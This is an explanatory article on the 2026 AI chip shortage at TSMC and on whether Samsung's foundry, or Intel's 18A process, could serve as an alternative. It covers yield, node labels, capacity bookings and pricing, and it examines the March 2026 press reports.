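# Samsung's foundry as the alternative to TSMC in the AI chip shortage of 2026

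## What is a foundry, and why can so few companies make the most advanced chips?

Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company best known for phones and memory chips, also runs a foundry, a business that manufactures chips designed by other companies. By far the largest foundry in the world is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes Nvidia's main AI processors. In 2026 demand for AI chips exceeded what TSMC could produce. In late March, newspapers in Taiwan and South Korea reported that customers had booked TSMC's most advanced production through 2028, and that some, including Nvidia and Tesla, were turning to Samsung as the only other company able to do the work. By then Samsung's foundry had been losing money for years and had lost some of its best-known customers to TSMC. Whether it could be a real alternative depends on what a foundry sells and why that work is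 so hard to move between companies.

### How a chip gets made

Nvidia designs processors but owns no chip factories, or fabs, so other companies make its chips. The industry calls companies like Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD "fabless." Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips, according to *How microchips are made*, a primer from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for printing chips. TSMC is a dedicated foundry, meaning it only manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC says this type of business began with its own founding in 1987, and in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

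Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Li (2023) describes the main steps in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light. Etching then opens up the pattern, and bombarding the silicon with ions changes how well parts of it conduct electricity. Machines then start the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up with one another to within nanometres. The whole process can take more than three months.

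Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. One wafer may hold thousands of small dies, or only a few dozen the size of an AI processor.

A bare die must be packaged before a data centre can use it. Packaging mounts the die on a base that connects it to the rest of the machine, and for an AI processor it also adds the memory. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, puts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Each stack sits on a logic chip called the HBM base die, which a foundry can also make.

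Nvidia's annual filing of February 2026 gives an idea of how many companies this takes. TSMC and Samsung produce its wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai assemble and test the finished products. (So a headline about Nvidia buying from Samsung may concern memory, wafers or both, and it's worth checking which.)

### Yield and utilisation

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, the foundry gets 36 good chips from it at a yield of 60% and 12 at a yield of 20%. The wafer costs about the same to process either way, so each good chip costs about three times as much at the lower yield.

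Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. In the simplest textbook model, fatal defects land on the wafer at random, and a die of area A escapes them with probability e^(−AD), where D is the average number of defects per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre yields about 90%, while an AI processor of 8 square centimetres made on the same line yields about 45%. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. Even so, a phone chip's yield is a poor guide to the yield of a large AI chip.

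Utilisation is the share of a fab's capacity that is in use. A fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month but starts only 25,000 is running at 50%. Moon (2026) points out in *Why TSMC's capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung's foundry* that depreciation, wages and maintenance costs continue regardless. A half-empty fab therefore spreads the same fixed costs over half as many wafers. If yield and utilisation both halve, the fixed cost per working chip quadruples.

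### What "3nm" means

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which companies give labels such as 4nm, 3nm and 2nm. The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production, which in 2026 were the 3nm and 2nm classes. TSMC calls its 3nm and 2nm families N3 and N2. Samsung calls its 4nm process SF4, its first 2nm process SF2, and its second-generation 2nm process SF2P.

Labels such as 5nm and 3nm are names, not lengths. If they were lengths, moving a circuit from 5nm to 3nm would cut its area by 64%, to (3/5)², or 36%, of the original. Samsung (2022) advertised a cut of 16% for its first 3nm process compared with its own 5nm process, and promised 35% for the second generation, which it also called 3nm.

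The label is even less useful for comparing companies, since each one picks its own. At 3nm, Samsung and TSMC used different kinds of transistor. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part (the gate) controls whether current flows through a strip of silicon (the channel). In the older design, the FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In a gate-all-around (GAA) transistor, the channel is a stack of thin flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. That gives the gate more control over the current, so the chip can run at a lower voltage. Samsung's 3nm process used GAA. TSMC kept the FinFET at 3nm and didn't switch until N2, its first process with such sheets, according to its annual report for 2025.

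Samsung's 3nm process used the newer GAA transistor, but James found in *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm*, an analysis from the chip-inspection firm TechInsights, that the wiring above the transistors was almost the same as in one of Samsung's 4nm processes. A fair comparison with TSMC's 3nm process would require making the same design on both and measuring its size, speed and power use.

### Why there are so few makers

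The most obvious barrier is money. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts the full plan for Samsung's Texas campus, with two fabs, a packaging plant and a research centre, at around $44 billion. Samsung's whole chip division, including memory, spent 46.3 trillion won (roughly $33 billion) on capital investment in 2024, according to Samsung (2025). TSMC spent about NT$246 billion on research and development alone in 2025. A fab's owner also commits most of this money before knowing whether the orders will come, and if too few do, the costs are spread over fewer chips.

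The finest layers of a leading-edge chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes machines that print with it, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). But these machines can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC and Samsung both have them and their results have been very different.

Learning probably accounts for more of the gap. Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding out why some dies failed, adjusting some of the thousands of steps, and waiting weeks or months for the next wafers. There is no obvious way to buy this experience. TSMC's 3nm process was in its fourth year of volume production in 2025, and the company was still bringing out new variants. A foundry with many customers runs more wafers and so finds its faults sooner, which helps it win the next customer and makes it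 harder for foundries with few customers to catch up.

The last barrier is that customers can't hand Samsung a layout drawn for TSMC's N3 process. Designers create a layout using software and a process design kit, a set of files that describes what one particular process can make, and add ready-made circuit blocks for standard jobs such as storing data or communicating with other chips. Dual sourcing, which means having a chip made by two foundries, therefore requires a separate physical design for each. TSMC counts around 93,000 titles in the library that it and its partners offer, 12% more than a year earlier, and around 4,000 design kits. Samsung has its own kits and works with the big design-software suppliers, including Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens.

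TSMC's management said that designing a product for an advanced process takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. Management was answering a question about a possible American rival and had an incentive to stress how hard switching is. But if the figures are roughly right, a customer that found TSMC full in March 2026 and started from nothing with Samsung would finish its design in 2028 or 2029 and reach large volumes later. Customers that already had a Samsung design would face a much shorter wait.

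### Samsung's road to 2nm

Samsung split its foundry from its chip design business in 2017, and in 2019 Jay Y. Lee, now its chairman, set out a plan to overtake TSMC as the largest contract chipmaker by 2030. Samsung then struggled to win orders big enough to fill the plants it was building, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung Electronics says it is not interested in spinning off foundry business* (2024), which also reports the split and Lee's plan.

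The best-documented loss is Qualcomm, which designs the Snapdragon phone processors. Early in 2022 TheElec, a Korean trade publication, cited unnamed sources who put Samsung's yield on Qualcomm's 4nm Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 at around 35%, and its yield on its own phone processor, the Exynos 2200, even lower. The Snapdragon did better partly because Qualcomm had sent an executive and engineers to the production site to help fix the problems. Qualcomm still moved part of the order to TSMC and gave TSMC all of the 3nm chip that was to follow. Nvidia had already taken a 7nm graphics chip to TSMC in 2021.

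Samsung responded by changing its transistor design early. *Samsung Starts 3nm Production* (Smith, 2022) reported that Samsung's 3nm process, which entered production in June 2022, was the first commercial process in the industry to use GAA transistors. In theory, this was a sensible plan, because every leading foundry would eventually have to make the same change, and Samsung would have years of practice by the time TSMC started.

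The first product was modest, though. James traced it to a bitcoin-mining machine, whose chip had no SRAM, the dense on-chip memory that large processors depend on. Leaving it out made the chip simpler to build and less prone to defects. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Foundry 3nm Gate All Around Process Node, 3GAE, Delayed* expected outside customers to wait until as late as 2024. TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, relayed a Korea Times report that the 3nm yield had stayed in single digits until the first quarter of that year and then reached about 20%. Mass production generally needs about 60%. These press and analyst estimates could be some way off, but they would have to be very wrong for the yield to have been high enough for mass production.

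By the autumn of 2024 the older lines were short of work as well. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Scale down Foundry Production* (2024) summarises a report in the Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper, that Samsung had switched off more than 30% of its 4nm, 5nm and 7nm lines at two of its Pyeongtaek fabs and might switch off about 50% by the end of the year. Orders from American technology companies had been weak, and Chinese chip designers, who had provided a large part of the 4nm and 5nm business, had ordered less than Samsung expected. Tom's Hardware likewise gives utilisation of around 50% for the second half of 2024. Samsung gave no utilisation figure, but in its results for the final quarter it attributed a fall in foundry profit to lower utilisation and research costs. It also described 4nm yields as stable. If that was accurate, the 4nm lines were idle more because of a lack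 of customers than because of problems with the process.

Samsung's foundry business improved in 2025. In its third-quarter results, Samsung (2025) reported better utilisation and record foundry orders, mainly for advanced nodes. On the earnings call, the company credited large 2nm orders in particular, according to Im's *Samsung Electronics* (2025); Tesla had signed a $16.5 billion contract in July. But orders for future chips don't fill production lines right away, and older technology seems to have filled them in 2025. TrendForce's *Samsung Q3 Profit Soars 158% to 12 Trillion Won* (2025), again drawing on the Korean press, credits new work at 4nm to 8nm and cites an estimate that the combined quarterly loss of the foundry and the chip design unit had halved, from about 2 trillion won to about 1 trillion.

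Samsung's foundry started mass production on its first 2nm process and began shipping 4nm HBM base dies in the last quarter of 2025, according to Samsung (2026). The first commercial 2nm product was the Exynos 2600, a processor for Samsung's own Galaxy phones. TSMC's 2nm process, N2, also went into volume production in 2025, even though Samsung had started using GAA transistors about three years earlier.

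### A foundry inside a memory company

Samsung's chip division has three businesses: memory, the foundry, and System LSI, which designs the Exynos. According to Ahn (2025) in *Spinoff or stay?*, this bothers foundry customers because they must hand over the designs of unreleased chips to a division that also includes a rival design team. Qualcomm's Snapdragon, for example, competes with the Exynos for places in the same Galaxy phones. Nvidia's filing lists Samsung both as a supplier of wafers and memory and as a competitor in processors for servers, cars and gaming devices.

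It is hard to tell how much business Samsung has lost because of this conflict. Analysts raised the concern with Reuters, and an unnamed industry source raised it with Ahn, but neither article cites a case of Samsung passing a customer's secrets to its own designers. Qualcomm and Nvidia both used the foundry despite the conflict, and TheElec's sources attributed Qualcomm's move to yield. The conflict probably counts against Samsung when customers have a choice, but matters less when TSMC is full.

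Selling or spinning off the foundry would remove the problem. Samsung Securities, an affiliate of the company, recommended this in 2022, along with a US stock market listing. Jay Y. Lee ruled it out in October 2024, telling Reuters, "We are hungry to grow the business." The foundry could also hardly have covered its own costs. Lee Jong-hwan, a former Samsung engineer who teaches at Sangmyung University, favours a split in principle but warned that a separate foundry could lose the memory business's financial support.

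That support has been large. Samsung doesn't publish the foundry's profit or loss, so the figures are estimates, and they usually combine it with System LSI. Nine analysts surveyed by Reuters put the two units' loss for 2023 at 3.18 trillion won ($2.4 billion) on average. In the first quarter of 2025, by the industry estimates Ahn cites, memory earned around 3 trillion won and the other two units lost 2 trillion. Memory prices then surged, and by the last quarter the division's operating profit was 16.4 trillion won, 82% of the whole company's, though the foundry was still losing money, according to Digital Today. A 2 trillion won loss, which took two thirds of the memory profit in the first quarter, would have taken little more than a tenth in the last. Tom's Hardware argues that memory profits gave the foundry years that a stand-alone company would not have had, and it is hard to see who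 else would have paid for a 2nm process whose first customer was Samsung's own phone business.

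## What did the March 2026 reports say, and was TSMC really full?

Samsung's foundry returned to the news after the Taiwanese business site cnYES reported on 22 March 2026 that Nvidia couldn't get enough capacity on A16, the most advanced member of TSMC's 2nm family, for Feynman, the AI chip platform it planned to launch in 2028. Nvidia and TSMC would therefore make only the most critical parts on A16 and the rest on a 3nm process, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Hits A Snag?*. By 24 March, Taiwan's Economic Daily News was reporting that customers had booked TSMC's 2nm production until 2028 and possibly beyond, according to TradingPedia (2026).

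### How the story spread

South Korean newspapers made this a story about Samsung. On 28 March, Asia Business Daily's *Even Nvidia Can't Secure Supply* cited Taiwan's Economic Daily News and unnamed industry sources. Chosun's *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge* credited the same newspaper "and other sources." The Korea Herald ran a similar article, which Benzinga, an American financial news site, summarised. English-language technology sites then retold the Korean versions. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* drew on Chosun. By 31 March, a Wccftech headline was calling Samsung's 2nm process the "World's Only Alternative," and NewMaxx (2026) reposted it in *TSMC Can't Keep Up With AI Demand*.

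Most of this coverage goes back to one Taiwanese newspaper, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. Neither Asia Business Daily nor Chosun quotes TSMC or any of the customers they name. Some details also changed on the way. In GMT8 Press' *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage* (2026), a news flash from 23 March, it is TSMC that plans to redesign Feynman, which is Nvidia's chip. (Chosun dates the Taiwanese report to "the 20th," two days before the cnYES story. Either an earlier version exists or the date is a mistake.)

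The news was also partly old. Before mass production started, Wccftech had already relayed a report in another Taiwanese newspaper, the United Daily News, that customers had booked all 2nm production for 2026. The March reports added a later date, a fab in Arizona and the mention of Samsung.

The fab in question is the fourth that TSMC plans at its Arizona site. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relayed the Economic Daily News on this on 24 March, in more careful terms than most of the later versions:

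| Version | Fourth Arizona fab | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Reports suggest that customers have booked it | No mention |
| Asia Business Daily | Fully booked before groundbreaking | "Speculation" that big technology companies may order more |
| Chosun | Fully reserved before construction | Has "secured" orders from Tesla and Nvidia |
| Korea Herald, via Benzinga | Nearing full allocation | The main alternative to TSMC |
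| PC Gamer | Reservations already closed | Tesla and Nvidia "have signed up" |

Even the date until which TSMC's 2nm production is booked is unclear. Asia Business Daily says "until 2028," Benzinga says "through 2028," and GMT8 Press says the queue runs past 2028. The difference matters a lot to a company hoping for wafers early in 2028.

### Had customers really moved to Samsung?

Chosun was right that Samsung had secured orders from Tesla and Nvidia, but Tesla had signed its contract the previous July. In April, an analyst asking TSMC about the Nvidia chip described it as part of a business Nvidia had acquired, which was still at Samsung "for historical reasons." Neither order shows that customers had recently turned to Samsung because TSMC was full. On that point, Asia Business Daily only speculated about what big technology companies might do.

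TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026), however, reported in early February that tight capacity at TSMC was forcing some major customers to consider Samsung and Intel. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that TSMC was losing business mostly because of its limited capacity. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, didn't dispute this. He replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that Tesla was still a customer.

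The reports about Feynman are weaker evidence for a move to Samsung than they may appear. If cnYES was right, Nvidia responded to a shortage of A16 by shifting parts of the chip to a different TSMC process. It may also have had other reasons. AMD's MI400 also uses more than one process, combining 2nm and 3nm parts, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Designers often save the newest and most expensive process for the parts that benefit most, so using more than one process for Feynman wouldn't by itself prove that Nvidia was short of wafers.

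### The shortage in 2026 was mostly at 3nm

TSMC's own statements leave little doubt that it was short of capacity. Wei said on the April call that supply was still "very tight" although the company was bringing in equipment as fast as it could, and he expected it to stay tight. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst said that he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked if the true figure was much larger. Wei wouldn't give a number, but called it "a very big gap."

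TSMC had an interest in saying this, since a long queue pleases investors and supports prices. But its results fit the claim. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 66.2% in the first quarter to 67.7% in the second, and TSMC attributed the rise partly to fuller fabs.

The March headlines were about 2nm, however, and TSMC was hardly selling any 2nm chips then. In the first quarter of 2026, 3nm chips brought in 25% of its wafer revenue, 5nm chips 36% and 7nm chips 13%. These add up to the full 74% that came from advanced processes, so 2nm brought in roughly nothing. The 2nm share was 3% in the second quarter and 8% in the third, while 3nm rose to 33%. Revenue lags production by some months, but an AI company that couldn't get enough chips in the spring of 2026 was almost certainly short of 3nm or older ones.

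Chiam and colleagues had described this 3nm shortage two weeks before the March reports. Phones and PCs had made up most of the demand for N3 since 2023. In 2026 all the main families of AI processors moved to it. Nvidia moved from its 4nm Blackwell chips to the 3nm Rubin, and Google and Amazon built their newest chips, the latest TPUs and Trainium3, on N3. The chips around the processors, such as Nvidia's Vera CPU and its network switches, needed N3 wafers too.

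Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving very little for phones and ordinary CPUs. They expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its capacity in the second half of 2026, but not to meet demand fully for another two years. Running above 100% is possible because a fab's official capacity assumes a normal pace, and TSMC was also sending some steps of the process to other fabs. These numbers come from the firm's own models, which it sells, and outsiders can't easily check them. TechInsights similarly reported that customers had booked 3nm capacity through 2026 and 2027.

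The older processes offered little relief. *TSMC Supply Tighter than Demand at the Leading Edge* (Brown, 2026) reported in May that TSMC's 4nm capacity was fully loaded, as was its 3nm capacity. So TSMC was full in 2026 on the processes that mattered to AI companies, although the shortage affecting them was different from the one reported in the headlines.

### What does it mean to book 2nm through 2028?

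The companies in the 2nm queue wanted their chips at different times. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relayed a timetable from Taiwan's Commercial Times in early February. The customers in 2026 would be mainly Apple and Qualcomm, with AMD starting on CPUs. Google was aiming for the third quarter of 2027 and Amazon for the fourth. Nvidia would follow with Feynman in 2028. The article also cited a report that Apple alone had secured more than half of the initial 2nm capacity.

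Nvidia's possible shortfall at 2nm was therefore a problem for 2028 and did not affect how many Rubin chips it could ship in 2026. Asia Business Daily's report that "even major client Nvidia" might not get enough 2nm capacity is easy to misread as a warning about 2026.

Much of the capacity in question also didn't exist yet. At a company symposium in April, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said that 2nm capacity would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Two years of growth at that rate would make capacity 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as large. After 2026, TSMC would thus still have to add roughly two thirds of the 2nm capacity that customers had reportedly booked for 2028. When an analyst asked in July whether 70% was still right, Wei said the figure was now higher.

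Hou also said that five fabs, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, would begin volume production of 2nm chips in 2026, and that first-year output would be 45% higher than 3nm output had been in 2023. TSMC doesn't publish wafer numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* takes the roughly 60,000 N3 wafers a month that the press reported for the end of 2023 and adds 45% to get about 90,000 for 2nm by the end of 2026. Growth of 70% a year would bring that to about 150,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. The method is rough because first-year output and year-end capacity can grow at different rates. Wccftech gives 100,000 for the end of 2026, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) mentions estimates as high as 140,000.

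It is unclear how firm the bookings were, because none of the reports explains whether a "booking" meant a contract, a deposit or an entry in a shared plan. TSMC plans with its customers well in advance, and a shared plan seems most likely for the fourth Arizona fab. The reports had that fab starting mass production around 2030, and in January TSMC was still applying for permits to build it, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Demand for capacity in Arizona was strong enough that TSMC added $100 billion to its investment there in July, but that doesn't confirm that customers had booked all of the fourth fab's output four years ahead.

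Wei didn't take customers' requests at face value. He said in July that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Each chief executive expects to win, but they can't all win the same market. Companies also have a reason to ask for more than they need during a shortage. If demand for AI chips fell, some of the reported bookings for 2028 would probably disappear, but companies were already losing sales in 2026 because they couldn't get enough wafers.

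### Why couldn't TSMC just make more?

TSMC was late to expand. According to Chiam and colleagues, the build-up of AI computing began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC also had a practice of not adding capacity to a process once it had reached the planned size. It dropped this practice for N3 and announced three additional 3nm fabs on the April call: one in Tainan for the first half of 2027, one in Arizona for the second half of 2027 and one in Japan for 2028.

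Even an urgent expansion takes years. The shell of the Arizona fab was complete in January 2026, but large-scale production was still at least a year and a half away. Wei said a fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. At that pace, a fab that TSMC decided on in March 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. According to the Commercial Times report that TrendForce relayed, contractors in Arizona had become faster, with construction time down from about three years for the first fab to between one and a half and two, but this shortens only the building stage.

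TSMC seems to have been limited more by buildings than by machines. Analysts asked about the supply of ASML's EUV machines on both the April and July calls, and in July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he didn't foresee any bottlenecks because the company arranged tools with suppliers well ahead. Chiam and colleagues also identify the constraint as cleanroom space, the filtered halls where the machines have to be installed. Tools got more expensive, though, and Wei gave inflation as one of the two main reasons for raising the budget in July.

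In the meantime TSMC was converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips and moving work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. TSMC counts 4nm as part of its 5nm family, so if 4nm was also full, as Brown reported, the conversion helps 3nm customers but takes capacity from customers of the 5nm family. That family still makes Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

TSMC was also afraid of building too much. When Hariharan asked in January about an AI bubble, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in a single year, compared with $101 billion over the previous three, and Wei said that getting it wrong would be "a big disaster." TSMC risked ending up with half-idle fabs, as Samsung had at 4nm. Wei spent months questioning the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips. He also checked their finances and found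 the companies "very rich." By July, TSMC was also checking the progress of data centre buildings and racks to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage.

Wei said the cloud companies replied that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should worry about that first. TSMC moved its budget towards $56 billion in April and to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July. Its earlier caution probably explains part of the 2026 shortage, because new fabs had to be under construction by 2023 or 2024 to help. That caution can't have slowed construction much by the middle of 2026, when TSMC said it was building as fast as it could.

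### Who got the wafers, and at what price?

TSMC didn't have enough wafers for everyone, so it had to decide which customers would get fewer than they wanted. In April the company insisted that it did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." Chiam and colleagues, who call TSMC a kingmaker, saw AI customers getting clear priority over phone and PC makers. They plausibly explain that AI customers got priority because their chips bring in more money, being larger and needing more complex packaging, and because AI had provided most of TSMC's growth. In July, Wei said TSMC worked with customers to allocate wafers among the different kinds of AI chip. TSMC's denial and Chiam and colleagues' account can both be true if TSMC treats rivals in the same market alike but gives the AI market more wafers, though outsiders can't see the allocation.

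Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of these to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin processors, and moving 25% would allow about 700,000, if there was enough memory and packaging. They thought such a shift might happen because expensive memory was raising phone prices and weakening demand for phones. It would have reduced the pressure on AI companies to look beyond TSMC, while giving phone chip designers more reason to do so.

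But packaging may not have been available. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that the shortage of CoWoS was easing, partly because TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for processors it couldn't make. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competitors who could package TSMC's chips, because they would let TSMC sell more wafers.

The reported price rises were small for such a shortage. GMT8 Press wrote that prices would rise for four more years. Dataconomy puts the increases at 3% to 5% a year until at least 2029 for processes below 5nm. It also puts the price of a 2nm wafer at over $30,000, compared with around $20,000 for 3nm. TSMC hasn't published these figures, and they may be wrong. At 5% a year, prices would be about 16% higher after three years, which is unlikely to persuade many AI companies to leave TSMC's queue.

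Wei said in July that TSMC could not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers wouldn't survive it. He described them as partners and called TSMC "very trustable." Keeping prices down also serves TSMC's own interests, since customers who feel exploited have more reason to pay for a second design at Samsung. But it also means that more companies want wafers than can have them, and some of Samsung's opportunity comes from companies that TSMC has turned down and that can't get wafers there by paying a little more.

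### TSMC's position in October

TSMC kept growing in 2026 even though it was said to be full. In January it forecast revenue growth of close to 30% for the year, and by October it expected 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Revenue was $35.9 billion in the first quarter and $46.7 billion in the third, and TSMC expected about $53 billion in the fourth, which would be nearly half as much again as in the first. Some of that increase came from more expensive chips. New processes usually lower the gross margin at first, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that 2nm shipments did so even as profit reached a record.

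TSMC kept its spending budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. It had spent about $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend about $19.4 billion more in the last three months of the year to reach the lower figure. The most it had spent in any of the first three quarters was $15.7 billion.

Wei expected annual 2nm output to double in 2027, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He also said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell if it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was building. Wei left more open than the March headlines, which had implied that the whole period to 2028 was already settled.

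By then, TSMC planned 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six plants elsewhere. It added another 3nm fab in Tainan, scheduled for the first half of 2028, and moved the second Arizona fab up to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the October earnings call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. None of this expansion would produce wafers in 2026. Customers who needed more 3nm chips before the middle of 2027 still depended mainly on extra output from TSMC's existing lines or on another customer giving up its share.

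TSMC did talk more openly about its rivals as the year went on. In April Wei said the company planned capacity for its customers' needs and not because of competitors. In July he said he always considered the competition. By October he was saying that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply chain sources heard the company asserting its bargaining power more openly.

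TSMC was evaluating sites in Texas, where Samsung was preparing its own new fab. TSMC was also in early talks with Tesla, the customer in Samsung's $16.5 billion contract, about a partnership with Terafab, a chip factory project Tesla had launched with SpaceX. TSMC's condition was that it would run any shared plant.

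## Was Samsung the only other company that could make these chips?

The Korean reports agreed that Samsung was the only alternative to TSMC at 2nm. Chosun wrote that only TSMC and Samsung could produce 2nm chips, and the Korea Herald, according to Benzinga, called Samsung the only other manufacturer able to do so. Asia Business Daily made the narrower claim that they were the only *foundries* that could. The difference matters because Intel was already producing chips of this class, but almost entirely for itself.

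PC Gamer questioned at the time whether Samsung was the only alternative, pointing to Intel's 18A process and its planned successor, 14A. It also noted that Intel was being "awfully cagey" about outside customers.

### The case for Samsung

Two days after Asia Business Daily's article, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a note from the market research firm IDC, listed what Samsung's foundry had achieved. Samsung was using its 2nm process, SF2, to make cryptocurrency-mining chips and the Exynos 2600. It also had its contract with Tesla and an order from Nvidia for an AI accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU.

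Only part of this supports the claim about 2nm. The Exynos is Samsung's own chip, and Tesla's chips were still to come. The mining chips were therefore the only 2nm product on Zeng's list that Samsung was already supplying to outside customers, and they are much simpler than AI processors.

Samsung's experience as a supplier is a better argument. It had made chips for Qualcomm, Nvidia and others for years, though with mixed results, and it had the design kits and ready-made circuit blocks that outside designers need. Intel had no comparable record with outside customers. Samsung could also offer older processes. AI companies in early 2026 were mostly short of 3nm and 4nm chips, and Samsung had 4nm lines that had recently been underused.

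### Intel's 18A

The "18A" stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8nm, which by itself means no more than any other node label. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) also counts 18A as a 2nm process. According to the report, Intel and Samsung both brought 2nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, Intel with its Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung with the Exynos 2600. The report forecast that TSMC's first would not arrive until the third quarter. So Chosun's version of the claim was already false when it appeared.

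Intel's output grew after that. In its second-quarter results, Intel (2026) reported the launch of its first server processor on 18A, the Xeon 6+. On the earnings call, Intel (2026) said 18A yields were ahead of expectations, without giving a figure, and called the growing volume "important validation" for outside customers. The claim has some merit, but Intel's engineers can adjust a chip and a process to suit each other, whereas an outside designer has to rely on the design kit.

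Intel appears to have made little for other companies. Its foundry had revenue of $5.42 billion in the first quarter, but the company subtracted $5.25 billion for sales between its own units (Intel, 2026). The difference, about $170 million or 3% of foundry revenue, roughly measures outside sales. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports $6.7 billion and $6.3 billion for the third quarter, which leaves about $0.4 billion, or 6%. Some of these outside sales were probably for packaging or older processes. Like Samsung's foundry, Intel's was losing money. It lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter and $1.9 billion in the third (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

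Intel had little room for outside customers anyway. In January it told investors that supply constraints had "meaningfully limited" its own sales. Luke James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, wrote for Tom's Hardware that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. Borecraft puts the ceiling for the 18A line at Fab 52 in Arizona at around 40,000 wafers a month, less than half the common estimate for TSMC's 2nm capacity at the end of 2026, though both numbers are uncertain. In October Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, still named the supply of Xeon processors as the immediate priority. Intel expected weak PC sales until at least the middle of 2027, which might free some wafers because Panther Lake is a PC chip.

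Intel also has the conflict of interest that bothers Samsung's customers, arguably to a greater degree. It competes with AMD in server processors and was preparing its own GPUs for AI, which is Nvidia's main business.

Customers had another reason to hesitate in the spring. In the risk factors published with its first-quarter results, Intel listed "a potential pause or discontinuation" of 14A if it couldn't secure enough committed demand. A customer that moves to a new foundry usually expects to stay for several generations of chips, and Intel wasn't promising a next one. By July Intel had dropped this wording and wrote about investing in 14A capacity, though it still listed the search for large outside customers as a risk.

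### What Intel has won since March

Intel's clearest success came on 18 November 2026, when Tan told a conference in Austin that the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel didn't name the customer. Its technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the contract was for 18A-P, an improved version, according to Stan (2026) in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. 18A-P had entered risk production in June, meaning Intel was making small batches to prove the process. Intel plans full-scale production from 2027, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"* for ZDNet Korea.

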